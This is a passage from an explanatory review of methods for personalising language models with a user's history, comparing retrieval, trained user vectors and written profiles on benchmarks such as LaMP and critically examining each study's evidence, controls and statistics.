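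score(d) = log p(y | x, d) − log p(y | x).

A language model supplies both probabilities. Suppose the recipe user asks what to cook for her sister's birthday, and the right answer among four options is mushroom pie. With no past messages, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.20. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Past message | Probability of the pie with this message | Ratio to 0.20 | Score |
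|---|---|---|---|
| "My sister's birthday dinner started late last year" | 0.21 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| "I haven't eaten meat for years" | 0.70 | 3.50 | 1.25 |
| "How long should I grill a steak?" | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

A similarity search would probably rank the first message highest, because it shares both the sister and the birthday with the request. The new score puts the second message far ahead and gives the third, which the brother sent, a negative value. Qin and colleagues call this score a log Bayes factor, but it is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which statisticians call pointwise mutual information. For the second message, that ratio is 3.5. A Bayes factor usually means the change in the odds, which for the same message go from 0.25 to 2.33, a factor of 9.3.

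The formula requires the right answer, which the system lacks when a user asks something new. Qin and colleagues therefore use the score only to label training data. They fine-tune a language model to read a request and a list of past messages, decide whether any are worth using, and name up to five. The same model then answers the request with the selected messages in its context.

To shorten the list that this model has to read, they first rank the history by a substitute score, log p(x | d) − log p(x), which measures how much a past message d raises the probability of the request x. They keep the top 20 messages (ten on one benchmark). They offer a proof that the substitute ranks messages as the original score does under two conditions. One is that the request adds no information about the answer y once the model has the message, so that p(y | x, d) = p(y | d). The other is that p(y |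 d) is about the same for every candidate message. But under these conditions the original score becomes log p(y | d) − log p(y | x), which is also about the same for every message, so there is no ranking for the substitute to match.

The substitute may also bring back the problem the method is meant to solve. A message about a birthday dinner makes a question about a birthday dinner more likely, whether or not the message helps answer it. If the message about meat falls outside the top 20, it never reaches the later steps.

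Qin and colleagues test the method on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Two come from MemBench, one on facts users stated and one on preferences they only implied. PersonaMem has users whose profiles change, and PrefEval tests whether a model remembers a preference. When Qwen3.5-9B answers the questions, the method averages 84.9 per cent, while the best competing memory system, MemoryBank, averages 65.6. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages are 82.1 and 71.7.

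However, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the model that answers, using 9,381 examples from the training portions of the same four benchmarks. The competing systems had a reader without this training. The tuned weights are the same for every user, so it is still one shared model, but the comparison mixes better retrieval with practice on the test's own format. Their further experiments with Qwen3.5-9B make it possible to separate the two:

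| Reader | How the past messages are chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | Similarity to the request | 62.4 |
| Not fine-tuned | MemoryBank | 65.6 |
| Not fine-tuned | The evidence score, computed with the right answer | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned | By a model trained on similarity labels | 82.6 |
| Fine-tuned | By a model trained on evidence labels | 84.9 |

The full method scores 22.6 points higher than a plain similarity search. Fine-tuning with ordinary similarity labels accounts for 20.2 of those points, and the evidence labels add the other 2.4. Almost all of the gain from evidence labels comes from the MemBench questions about implied preferences, where accuracy falls from 77.3 to 68.6 per cent without them, a difference of 17 out of 194 questions. The evidence labels make no difference on PersonaMem.

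The third row matters most for a language model without special training. In that row, the system uses the right answer to choose messages, which no real service could do, and it still beats MemoryBank by less than half a point. The small model that computes the scores has 0.8 billion weights and may predict poorly what helps a larger one. The distinction between topic and evidence is still sound, but these results don't show that a frozen language model gains much from it. Qin and colleagues caution against attributing the whole gap to retrieval.

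### Deciding not to retrieve

Retrieved items can also make a model get an answer wrong that it would have got right without them. *IntPro*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), studies this with a small model that guesses what a person is trying to do, such as whether a reader who highlights a technical term wants a definition, a comparison or the history of the idea. In one case, a reader highlighted "cyber kill chain" and wanted a definition. The model first guessed this correctly, but changed its guess to historical background after retrieving a record about a nearly identical term.

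Their model can answer directly or search the user's past records first. When it searches, it writes one or more guesses at what the user wants and looks for records whose explanations are similar to those guesses. This is another way to avoid the problem of topic, but it requires each record in the history to be labelled with the user's true intent.

Reinforcement learning teaches the model when to search. For each training example it makes eight attempts, and α is the share that succeed. On top of the normal reward for a correct guess, a correct direct answer earns α and a wrong one loses 1 − α. With retrieval, a correct answer earns 1 − α and a wrong one loses α. Working out the expected rewards shows that retrieval pays only if

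p(correct with retrieval) − p(correct without) > α − ½.

If six of the eight attempts succeed, α is 0.75 and training favours retrieval only if it is at least 25 percentage points more accurate. If only two succeed, the threshold is −25 points, so training favours retrieval even when it is somewhat less accurate. The rule therefore trains the model to search the history when a case is hard, although difficulty is only a rough guide to whether the history will help.

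Liu, Wu and colleagues compared this policy with two fixed ones, using the same trained model (Qwen3-4B). The data were highlighted passages, scripted dialogue in which the "users" are fictional characters, and posts on the Chinese platform Weibo.

| Policy | Highlights | Dialogue | Weibo posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 48.7% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Always retrieve | 45.4% | 66.9% | 77.2% |
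| Model decides | 51.5% | 69.7% | 79.6% |
| Share of cases in which the model retrieves | 12% | 20% | 45% |

Always retrieving gave worse results than never retrieving on two of the three tasks. Choosing at random when to retrieve, at the same overall rate, gave accuracies 2.5 to 3.4 points below the model's own choices, so the benefit comes from picking the right cases. A perfect choice between its answers with and without retrieval would add another six or seven points. However, the model was trained to choose, so forcing it to follow a fixed policy may have lowered the scores in the first two rows.

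Qin and colleagues' method makes a similar decision about whether and what to retrieve, but removing the component responsible lowered average accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.90 per cent. Most of their questions are about the user's past, so there is less to gain from ignoring it.

### When no single item states the preference

Suppose a traveller has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free museum and rented a compact car. He asks an assistant to book a flight but doesn't mention a class. Economy is the sensible guess, but a retriever that searches his history for flights will find none. The history also contains no statement that he likes to save money, and each of his earlier choices is weak evidence of this on its own.

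*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,695 requests with a missing value. In about 29 per cent of them, that value never occurs in the user's history. When the request came without surrounding conversation, GPT-5 scored 40.7 with the whole history in its prompt, 34.5 with Mem0 and 29.6 with ordinary retrieval, because selecting a few items removed the pattern spread across many. When the request came with the opening of the current conversation, retrieval scored higher than the full history, at 64.9 against 58.8.

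Their own method, PREFINE, has a language model write a text profile of the user's preferences after each session. A checking step compares the profile with the whole record and sends it back for revision up to five times. PREFINE scored 66.2 on the requests without conversation. On those whose missing value never appeared in the history, it scored 39.9, compared with 21.2 for full-history prompting. The benchmark suits this approach because its designers gave every history a dominant preference. Even so, the benchmark shows a limit of retrieval that a better similarity score wouldn't remove, since the evidence for a preference is in the combination of items.

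### Borrowing from similar users

A short history may contain nothing relevant to retrieve. The service could then search other people's histories as well. For example, if a new user has made only three choices between answers, the service could find earlier users who made similar choices and show the model what those users later preferred.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, set up a benchmark for methods of this kind. They argue that one person's feedback can never cover more than a tiny part of the answers a language model could give, so a service has to learn across users. Their data consists of 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight good answers from different language models. Since they needed far more users than they could recruit, they simulated them with ten reward models, which are networks trained to score answers as human raters would. Simulated user i gives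 answer y to prompt x the score

Rᵢ(x, y) = Σ_b wᵢ_b · RM_b(x, y),

where RM_b is the b-th reward model and the weights wᵢ_b, drawn at random, differ from user to user. The resulting users disagree a good deal. The most popular answer won a majority of votes on only about half the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead asked a single reward model to judge on behalf of people with various written descriptions, it was close to 90 per cent.

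The simulation probably makes borrowing look easier than it is. In it, ten weights describe each user completely, so a few choices reveal a lot about the rest, and among many users there will usually be someone with nearly the same weights. Real people's tastes may not be so simple. Two policy analysts may agree on three answers and still want different lengths. Borrowing would then pull Ruth towards the average of people who resemble her, much as an encoder does with a short history.

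Including other people's records in a prompt also creates a privacy risk, because the model may repeat them. Liu, Wu and colleagues avoid this by searching only the user's own records, so their system has little to retrieve for a new user.

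## Which method predicts a user's behaviour better?

Liu and colleagues compared PPlug with retrieval on the six LaMP tasks whose data are public. Both methods used the same frozen model, FlanT5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights. PPlug gave it a single user vector, and retrieval gave it the text of four past items. Liu and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing those items: BM25, recency, Contriever and the four trained systems of Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (ROPG-RL, ROPG-KD and two versions of RSPG). For retrieval, the table shows the best of the seven results on each task. Ratings are scored by mean absolute error, where lower is better, and the last three tasks are scored by ROUGE-1.

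| Task | No history (validation) | Best retriever (validation) | PPlug (validation) | Best retriever (test) | PPlug (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice | 0.498 | 0.682 | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.700 |
| Film tags | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.565 | 0.430 | 0.559 |
| Product ratings | 0.335 | 0.246 | 0.231 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| News headlines | 0.173 | 0.207 | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.211 |
| Paper titles | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.487 | 0.483 | 0.487 |
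| Tweets | 0.454 | 0.468 | 0.536 | 0.461 | 0.537 |

PPlug has a large lead on film tags and tweets, but the differences on the other tasks are small. On the validation set, it tagged about 210 more of the 1,410 films correctly than the best retriever did. Its lead on ratings is 0.015 stars per review. On citation choice, it got three fewer of the 1,500 requests right.

The version of the paper published in 2025 reports both test and validation scores, and they mostly agree. The exception is citation choice, where PPlug leads by 42 requests on the test set. Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 1,500 requests, a gap of that size could plausibly be due to chance, unlike the gap on film tags.

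Two features of the design limit what the scores can show. Liu and colleagues used LaMP's time-based split, so PPlug had trained on earlier items from the people it was tested on, and the results may not hold for new users. They also capped the language model's input at 256 tokens, which is too short for four past items if each takes about 100 tokens, as Yoon and colleagues estimate. If the cap also applied to the retrieval prompts, the model received only part of the retrieved text, while PPlug's vector took up only one input position.

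FlanT5-XXL also dates from 2022, and newer models may make better use of examples in a prompt. Liu and colleagues tried PPlug with Llama 2 7B but did not rerun the retrieval methods with it. PPlug's accuracy on film tags rose to 0.585, but its rating error also rose, from 0.231 to 0.259. Changing the language model changed the rating error by almost twice PPlug's lead over retrieval.

In the first version of the paper, from 2024, Liu and colleagues suggested that the two large leads arose because film tags and tweets depend on a person's general tastes and habits of language, which a few retrieved items may fail to convey. They left this explanation out of the published version. It may be right, but PPlug's training could also account for much of the difference.

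### What PPlug learns besides the user

PPlug trains on 5,073 answered requests for film tags and 20,000 for ratings. This training adjusts the encoder for requests, the projector that produces the user vector, and an instruction vector placed before that vector. The retrieval methods ROPG and RSPG learn which items to put in the prompt, but the model receives those items as ordinary text, without a vector trained for the task. PPlug and retrieval therefore differ both in how they represent the user and in how much training goes into the model's input.

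Such practice can improve answers for everybody. Training can teach PPlug which of the 15 film tags are common, or what a typical tweet looks like, and neither is specific to one person. The tweet results fit this explanation well. Four of the seven retrieval methods scored below the model with no history, and the best gained only 0.014, while PPlug gained 0.082. The task is to turn a machine's rewording back into a tweet, and a model that has learned how people in general write tweets would do better at it. PPlug's vector may also convey something about a person's writing that their actual tweets don't.

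When Liu and colleagues removed the instruction vector, accuracy on film tags fell only from 0.565 to 0.551, and the rating error didn't get worse. This doesn't show that most of the improvement comes from the user's history, as they conclude, because the projector can store the same general lessons as the instruction vector. Two-layer networks like PPlug's normally end by adding a trained vector b, as the projection in Embedding-to-Prefix does. PPlug averages the network's outputs with weights that add up to one, so b reaches the language model unchanged, whatever the history contains. It can therefore act as a second instruction vector, shared by all users, that remains when the first is removed. Even without b, the projector could turn any user's history into much the same general instruction, because the past items in a task have a lot in common (all of them are film descriptions with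 tags, for example).

A wrong-user control, in which the trained model receives another viewer's vector for each film, would help to separate the two effects. If accuracy stayed near 0.55, most of PPlug's gain would come from practice at the task. If it fell to about 0.33, the score without any history, the gain would depend on having the right person's vector. Liu and colleagues report no such control in the published paper or in the main text of the first version. The concern is real because Embedding-to-Prefix kept most of its gain on Persona-Chat when it used the wrong person's vector.

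Using another person's vector as a control may mislead the model, which would make the personal part of the gain look too large. Two more conditions would be useful. One would train an instruction vector without any history, to measure the gain from task training alone. The other would add a trained instruction vector to the retrieved text, so that both methods had the same task training. Without these runs, PPlug's scores show that the whole trained system beats untrained prompts, but not that a vector represents a person better than retrieved text does.

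### How much of the history PPlug needs

PPlug's other supposed advantage is that it uses the whole history. Liu and colleagues tested this with a variant that kept only the four items with the highest weights. A second variant kept all the items but weighted them equally, and a third added one past item as text in front of the vectors. They scored all three on the validation set.

| Task | PPlug | All items, equal weights | Top four items | PPlug with one retrieved item |
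|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice | 0.680 | 0.679 | 0.675 | 0.687 |
| Film tags | 0.565 | 0.564 | 0.492 | 0.545 |
| Product ratings (error) | 0.231 | 0.232 | 0.239 | 0.215 |
| News headlines | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.205 | 0.220 |
| Paper titles | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.498 |
| Tweets | 0.534 | 0.535 | 0.530 | 0.547 |

When PPlug uses only four items from a user's history, its accuracy on film tags drops from 0.565 to 0.492. That is still 0.076 above the best retriever, which also uses four items, so using the whole history accounts for about half of PPlug's lead on this task. The other half must come from something else, such as its training or the items it selects. With four items, PPlug loses its lead on headlines but keeps about nine-tenths of it on tweets, so using the whole history can't be the main reason for its advantage on tweets.

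Liu and colleagues also varied the number of selected items from two to eight. Scores generally rose as the number grew but stayed below those for the full history, except on tweets. The researchers suggest that PPlug loses little by selecting from people's short tweet histories, and that selection may even remove noise.

The equal-weights variant is more surprising. PPlug is designed around weighting past items by their similarity to the request, yet a plain average does almost as well. On film tags, the difference is about one film in 1,410, though F1 falls a little more, from 0.501 to 0.492. Scores on tweets improve slightly. PPlug's scores on these tasks are therefore little evidence that a user's vector should depend on the request. A user's plain average is the same for every request, so a service could compute it once and store it.

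A plain average over many films could work because it records how often a user chooses each tag. A viewer who labels half of all films "twist ending" will probably use that tag again, but four films similar to the new one give a poor estimate of how often the viewer uses it. Retrieval would need many more films in the prompt to convey that frequency.

Liu and colleagues also found that PPlug did better for people with longer histories. They divided users into three equal groups by history length. The root mean square error on ratings fell from 0.548 in the shortest group to 0.522 in the longest, and ROUGE-1 on titles rose from 0.474 to 0.499. They conclude that longer histories provide more information. But they don't report how well the model predicts each group without using any history, so the difference may arise because prolific reviewers are easier to predict.

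### Adding retrieved text to a vector

A service can also combine the two methods. In the last column of the table, the model receives PPlug's vector together with the text of the most similar past item. Liu and colleagues trained this hybrid on the same data as PPlug, so comparing it with PPlug is much fairer than the comparison with retrieval alone.

The hybrid does better on five of the six tasks. The rating error falls by 0.016, slightly more than PPlug's lead over the best retriever. Liu and colleagues suggest that the vector supplies a general picture of the user, while the retrieved item adds detail relevant to the request. If our shopper reviews another kettle, the vector may make a low rating more likely, while the earlier review shows what this shopper thought deserved two stars.

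On film tags, however, adding the retrieved item lowers accuracy from 0.565 to 0.545, so about 28 more films get the wrong tag, possibly because the model copies the retrieved film's tag. Two thrillers can have similar descriptions even though the viewer tagged one for its ending and the other for its violence. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they leave the question of when a service should use the vector, the retrieved text or both to later work.

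Adding a compact representation to retrieved text doesn't always help either. When Yoon and colleagues put a written summary of the user in the prompt with retrieved reviews, the rating error was 0.335, compared with 0.285 for five retrieved reviews and no summary. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they didn't train the model to combine the two sources, which may explain why only Liu's hybrid helped.

### A written profile compared with retrieval

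Yoon and colleagues compared retrieval with a text profile rather than a vector. No part of the profile is trained through the model, so neither method has the advantage PPlug gets from training.

In PersonaLink, the method of Yoon and colleagues, a frozen model writes a profile from the user's history. The model then uses the profile to label some of the user's past items, for which the correct labels are known. It rewrites the profile to correct the labelling mistakes and keeps the new version if that version scores no worse on the same items. Repeating this process after the first round brought no clear improvement. Yoon and colleagues tested 200 users on each of two tasks, news categories and product ratings, and used BM25 for retrieval.

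| What the model reads | News accuracy | News F1 | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 0.645 | 0.388 | 0.500 |
| Another user's profile | 0.665 | 0.393 | 0.565 |
| The user's own profile, after two rounds | 0.745 | 0.514 | 0.455 |
| One retrieved item | 0.695 | 0.531 | 0.415 |
| Five retrieved items | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.285 |
| Ten retrieved items | 0.785 | 0.601 | 0.290 |
| Twenty retrieved items | 0.790 | 0.604 | 0.250 |
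| The whole history | 0.715 | 0.526 | 0.280 |

On news categories, retrieving five items gave the right answer for four more of the 200 users than the profile did. That difference isn't statistically significant, and Yoon and colleagues call the result a tie, but a test with 200 users could easily miss a real difference of several percentage points. The F1 scores are further apart, at 0.608 for retrieval and 0.514 for the profile, so the profile probably does worse on rare categories.

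The news task again reveals little about preferences. One profile includes a rule to file articles under politics if they mention Hillary Clinton or discuss the Democratic Party's internal affairs, a rule that would suit almost any journalist.

Retrieval is clearly better at predicting ratings. Across 200 reviews, the model's guesses were off by a total of 57 stars with five retrieved reviews and 91 with the profile. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Predicting a rating requires knowing what separates a person's three-star reviews from their four-star ones. Old reviews with their stars show this directly, while a profile has to describe it in words. One profile that Yoon and colleagues print includes an instruction to give 4.5 stars to a book the reviewer calls "brilliantly written", although LaMP's ratings are whole numbers.

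Like the profile, PPlug compresses the history, but its rating error was slightly lower than that of the best retriever in its own comparison. The profile's error therefore doesn't mean that compact representations are generally bad at predicting ratings. The problem may be that the profile expresses a numerical habit in prose, or that it wasn't trained, whereas PPlug learned from 20,000 rated reviews how to turn a history into a useful signal. Neither experiment tests a trained vector against an untrained one on this task, so they can't separate these explanations. The absolute errors in the two studies aren't comparable because the models and samples differ.

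Retrieval's rating predictions did not improve steadily as the number of items grew, although Yoon and colleagues write that they keep improving. The error was 0.290 with three items, 0.285 with five, 0.290 with ten and 0.250 with twenty. The rise between five and ten items amounts to one star in total over 200 reviews. With the whole history, about 18,800 tokens, the error was 0.280, so more text did not always help.

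The paper also contains some smaller inconsistencies. It defines PersonaLink after one round as identical to an older summary method, yet one table gives the two different rating errors, 0.425 and 0.450. It also reports a gap of 0.165 between the profile and retrieval with three items, then describes retrieval with 20 items as "a further 0.205" better than the profile, although 0.205 is the whole difference. None of these inconsistencies is large enough to reverse the result on ratings.

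Putting the whole history in the prompt worked less well on news than retrieving five items, although PPlug generally benefited from using the whole history. A vector can combine hundreds of items without making the prompt longer. A model reading 18,800 tokens has to find the useful parts itself, and the model in this test may have been poor at that. Current models handle long prompts better, so the gap may have narrowed.

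### Does MUSE confirm the result?

*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) also reports the same large advantage for retrieval on ratings. It tested MUSE, a method meant to improve the instructions for writing text profiles. A language model repeatedly rewrites one set of instructions, using its mistakes on 40 users. The version that performs best on 30 other users is then used to write profiles for 200 new users.

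The rewritten instructions gave a rating error of 0.425, compared with 0.400 for the originals. Accuracy on news categories was 0.765 with the rewritten instructions and 0.775 with the originals. Neither difference is significant, so the rewriting brought no clear benefit. Retrieval with 20 items had a rating error of 0.250. The 95 per cent interval for its lead over MUSE runs from 0.095 to 0.260.

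The results from Byrne and colleagues and from PersonaLink should count as one piece of evidence about retrieval. Both papers use the same test code, and most of their scores for the comparison methods are identical to the third decimal place. For example, in both papers the model without a history has an accuracy of 0.645 and a rating error of 0.500, and retrieval with five items has 0.765 and 0.285. Yet Byrne and colleagues name their model as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion weights, while Yoon and colleagues describe theirs as "7B-class". Two different models would be very unlikely to produce so many identical scores, so one of the descriptions may be wrong, or one team may have reused the other's results.

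Byrne and colleagues also built profiles from the wrong person's history for the same 30 users they had used to choose the instructions. Accuracy on news was 0.800 with the wrong histories and 0.833 with the right ones, which isn't a significant difference. They draw the broader conclusion that the score used to improve the instructions can't be used to tell whether a profile belongs to the right person. But they tested only two requests per user, so the gap amounts to two answers out of 60. The interval for the difference runs from −0.050 to 0.117, which includes quite large benefits from using the right history. In their larger test on 200 people, the right person's profile gave a benefit of 8 to 9 percentage points, at least with the older methods.

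### What wrong-user controls show

The larger test, which both papers report, replaces each person's profile with one made from a stranger's history. On news, the person's own profile raised accuracy by ten points over no profile, while a stranger's raised it by two, so about four-fifths of the gain depended on using the right person's history. On ratings, a stranger's profile raised the error from 0.500 with no profile to 0.565, while the person's own profile lowered it to 0.455. A generous reviewer's profile can evidently make predictions worse for a harsh reviewer.

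However, these controls apply only to the profiles. Neither paper gives the model a stranger's past reviews, so we don't know how much of retrieval's much larger gain on ratings is personal. Any set of reviews with star ratings may show the model how reviewers in general use the scale. If five strangers' reviews of kettles reduced the error to 0.35, for instance, less than a third of the total improvement would come from the shopper's own history. A service could then get most of retrieval's benefit without storing each shopper's reviews.

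The evidence for PPlug and the evidence for retrieval thus have the same gap. PPlug's gain may come partly from learning the task in general during training, and retrieval's gain may come partly from seeing worked examples, whichever user they came from. A fair test of both methods would replace each user's data with another user's.

### Writing like a particular person

Cho and Cheong used a wrong-user control when comparing vectors with text. They tested the methods on 360 people absent from training, 120 from each of three collections of writing. The same frozen model answered questions as each person, and only the information about the person varied between methods.

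Cho and Cheong used a ready-made encoder to turn real people's posts into vectors, and trained a simple statistical model to predict personality labels from those vectors. They then asked the language model eight neutral questions, such as how it would react to a cancelled plan, and 12 interview questions about situations that tend to reveal a trait. They applied the statistical model to the answers and checked whether its predictions matched each person's documented personality.

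Kaggle MBTI has Myers-Briggs types that forum users reported themselves. Essays has yes-or-no labels for the Big Five traits, a standard set in personality research, and PANDORA has numerical scores for the same traits. The table below gives the results for the interview questions. The first two columns show AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, and the third shows the correlation between predicted and documented scores, where 0 means no relationship.

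| What the model reads about the person | Kaggle MBTI | Essays | PANDORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted vector, after refinement | 0.782 | 0.588 | 0.164 |
| Vector from the encoder alone | 0.729 | 0.573 | 0.143 |
| PPlug, rebuilt for this test | 0.632 | 0.589 | 0.208 |
| DEP, rebuilt for this test | 0.643 | 0.595 | 0.156 |
| A statement of the person's predicted traits | 0.655 | 0.526 | 0.079 |
| A written summary of ten posts | 0.578 | 0.532 | 0.118 |
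| Five of the person's posts | 0.656 | 0.567 | 0.104 |
| Another person's fitted vector | 0.468 | 0.513 | 0.034 |
| Nothing | 0.556 | 0.487 | −0.006 |

On Myers-Briggs types, the refined vector beats every alternative, and another person's vector does no better than guessing. General practice is a weaker explanation for this result than for PPlug's scores on LaMP, because a vector that improved every answer in the same way would not help the scorer tell one person from another.

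The lead disappears on the other two collections. On Essays, the other vector methods score about the same as the refined vector, and five raw posts come close. The statement of predicted traits does best there with neutral questions. On PANDORA, PPlug has the highest correlation with interview questions, and the encoder's vector matches it with neutral questions. Every vector method beats every text method on PANDORA under both sets of questions, but even a correlation of 0.208 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

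The size of the Myers-Briggs lead also depends on how the answers are scored. Cho and Cheong's main scorer uses the same writing-style encoder that builds the vectors, which could favour their method, so they repeated the scoring with two unrelated encoders. In the interviews, the refined vector's lead over five raw posts shrinks from 0.126 to 0.041 with RoBERTa-large, but is 0.135 with MiniLM.

Refinement, the 30 seconds of fitting per person, also makes a large difference. Without it, the encoder's vector reaches an AUC of 0.611 in the interviews under RoBERTa-large scoring, compared with 0.645 for five raw posts. Under MiniLM scoring, the vector does better than the posts, with 0.724 compared with 0.655. A service that skips refinement therefore has a less certain advantage over pasting some posts into the prompt.

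This experiment doesn't test retrieval as most services would use it. Cho and Cheong put five posts in the prompt without choosing them for their relevance to the question. A retriever could have found what the person wrote about a cancelled plan or a party, which might reveal more than five unrelated posts. The vector methods also had more of each person's writing, since the encoder alone takes up to 32 posts. They were trained for 30,000 steps, while the text prompts again had no training.

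The rebuilt PPlug is also not quite the system that Liu and colleagues tested. Cho and Cheong gave it a different encoder and 24 vectors per person instead of one, to match their own method. Fitting vectors to individuals predicted Myers-Briggs types better than this version of PPlug did, but that is little evidence of how the two methods would compare on film tags or ratings.

The labels are also an uncertain measure of success. Cho and Cheong warn that their scorers may respond partly to topic or vocabulary. If introverts on a forum often discuss video games, a model that mentions games would look introverted to the scorer. Mentioning games may still count as imitating the person, but it isn't clear that a user would want an assistant to answer this way.

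### How the answer depends on the task

For writing style, the evidence favours a trained vector, but by less than the headline scores suggest. Cho and Cheong's wrong-user control shows that a vector can carry information about a particular writer into the model's answers. PPlug's high scores on tweets also favour a vector, but may be due largely to training on the task. A service that has little training data, or can use a model only through text, could reasonably start with examples of the user's writing, since the vector's advantage over well-chosen examples has not yet been measured.

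The best method for predicting which category a user will choose depends on what determines the choice. PPlug's results on film tags suggest that a user embedding helps when a habit is spread over many past choices. For news, a few rules about subjects predict most choices, so a text profile is nearly as accurate as retrieval, and people can read and correct it. If rare categories matter, retrieval looks safer.

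Predicting calibrated numbers, such as star ratings, requires examples or training, so a prose profile alone is a poor choice. A shopper's old reviews show what two stars mean to that shopper, and PPlug can learn to convey something similar in a vector. Among the variants Liu and colleagues tested, the vector combined with one retrieved review had the lowest error.

Vectors are least suited to recalling specific facts. If Ruth asks for the same layout as her briefing on pesticides, retrieval can put that briefing in the prompt, but an average over 100 requests is unlikely to preserve the layout of one of them. None of the comparisons above tests this directly, because the LaMP tasks involve predictions about new items rather than details of old ones.

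*UQABench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than PPlug, is a benchmark built from clicks on the Chinese shopping site Taobao by 184,520 people, averaging about 170 clicks each. An encoder first learns to predict the next item a person will click. The experimenters then freeze the encoder and train an adapter that converts its vectors into soft prompts. They train the adapter either alone or together with the language model, and only the first option keeps the language model frozen.

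Some of the benchmark's questions are about what the person will click next, and others are about their interests. A third group tests whether the vectors preserve the record itself, for example by having the model name the last three items the person clicked or count how many times they clicked on a certain category.

Of these last two questions, the one that requires counting is harder for retrieval. A retriever that selects by recency can put the last three clicks in the prompt, so the model only has to read them. Counting requires every matching click, and a retriever that returns five items can't show the model that there were 30. PPlug's average doesn't contain the count either. A service would do better to count the entries in its database and give the model the total.

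## Can either method tell a lasting preference from a passing want?

Ruth asked for detail 90 times over many months, then for brevity ten times in the week of her deadline. To see what averaging and retrieval make of this, suppose that each entry in a history has two parts:

sᵢ = L + pᵢ.

Here sᵢ is the score of entry i, L is the user's lasting preference, and pᵢ is the effect of passing circumstances, such as a deadline or a bad mood. The service records only sᵢ, the sum of L and pᵢ. In Ruth's case L is 1, and pᵢ is 0 in the first 90 entries and −2 in the last 10.

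### Averaging and selecting

The average of n entries equals L plus the average of their passing parts. If the passing parts are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. With σ² = 4, as in the earlier example of short histories, the variance is 1 for four entries and 0.04 for 100. The average over a long history therefore comes close to L even if nobody has identified which entries were passing wants.

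Choosing k entries gives a variance of σ²/k only if the choice is unrelated to their passing parts, and often it is related. A deadline affects several requests in a row, usually on related subjects, so a retriever that selects by date or similarity can collect entries with the same passing part. If Ruth's deadline concerned regulations like the one she asks about on Monday, the retriever could return several requests she made under that deadline.

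| How the service combines Ruth's history | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all 100 requests | (90 − 10)/100 | 0.80 |
| The latest four | −4/4 | −1.0 |
| The four most similar, three of them brief | (1 − 3)/4 | −0.5 |
| All 100, with five times the weight on brief ones | (90 − 50)/(90 + 50) | 0.29 |

The plain average is closest to her lasting preference of 1. The last row shows a result PPlug's soft weights could produce if the brief requests from the deadline resembled the new one more closely. The weights would give those requests more influence than a plain average does, but would still count the other 90, which retrieval would discard.

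These numbers measure only the direction in which each context shifts the frozen model's output. A language model doesn't average the requests in its prompt, and it may be able to use their wording. If one request says "I have five minutes before a meeting", the model can give that request less weight, whereas a vector that blends the requests would probably lose the remark. So even when retrieval picks the wrong requests, their text can contain evidence that they were exceptions.

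PPlug is less accurate on film tags when it uses only its top four items. This fits the arithmetic, but it may just reflect a poorer estimate of how often each viewer uses each tag.

### Where averaging goes wrong

The variance shrinks to σ²/n only if the passing parts are independent. If any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ],

which never falls below ρσ². With σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.2, 100 entries give a variance of 0.83, about what five independent entries would give.

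A service can reduce this problem by averaging over occasions instead of entries. Suppose Ruth's first 90 requests cover 30 weeks. If each week counts once, her average is (30 − 1)/31 = 0.94, because the deadline is only one week of 31. This works for a single burst of requests but not for passing wants that recur. If one week in four brings a deadline, the weekly average is 0.5, which represents a medium length that Ruth never asks for.

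Averaging also fails when a preference holds in only one context. Suppose Ruth also plans holidays with the assistant and always wants short answers there. If half her requests are about travel, her average is zero, which is wrong for both subjects. Retrieval by topic would handle this well, as it would bring up travel requests for a travel question. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) has a formula that allows for such cases:

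Y = τ + s(X) + ε.

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) separates behaviour (Y) into a stable level (τ), a response to the situation X (s(X)), and noise (ε). Averaging a user's past behaviour estimates τ plus the average of s(X) over past situations. Retrieval can estimate τ + s(X) for the present situation, but only if the past items that resemble the request also come from a similar situation. It can find relevant travel requests because they share similar wording. But a request from a hurried week may look just like one from a calm week, in which case the resemblance doesn't help predict what the user wants.

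### What people do and what they endorse

Even a perfect estimate of L would describe only what Ruth tends to do or say. Training fits both PPlug's vectors and the retrievers of Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani to users' recorded choices, and people sometimes make choices they would rather not have made.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this conflict for someone using a media feed. They divide the person into an impulsive self, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The item draws the impulsive self on to the next one with probability p, whether or not the reflective self wants to continue. A wanted item is worth v on average, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and the time spent on either would be worth W elsewhere.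 The expected benefit to the reflective self, S, and the expected number of items viewed, T, are

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the extra items viewed on impulse. If S would be negative, the person stays away.

Suppose two viewers both have v = 1.5 and W = 1. The first wants ten videos on average and then stops (q = 0.9, p = 0), for a benefit of 10 × 0.5 = 5. The second wants seven on average but watches three more (q = 6/7, p = 0.75), for a benefit of 7 × 0.5 − 3 × 1 = 0.5. Both watch ten videos on average, so the service can't tell them apart by average session length.

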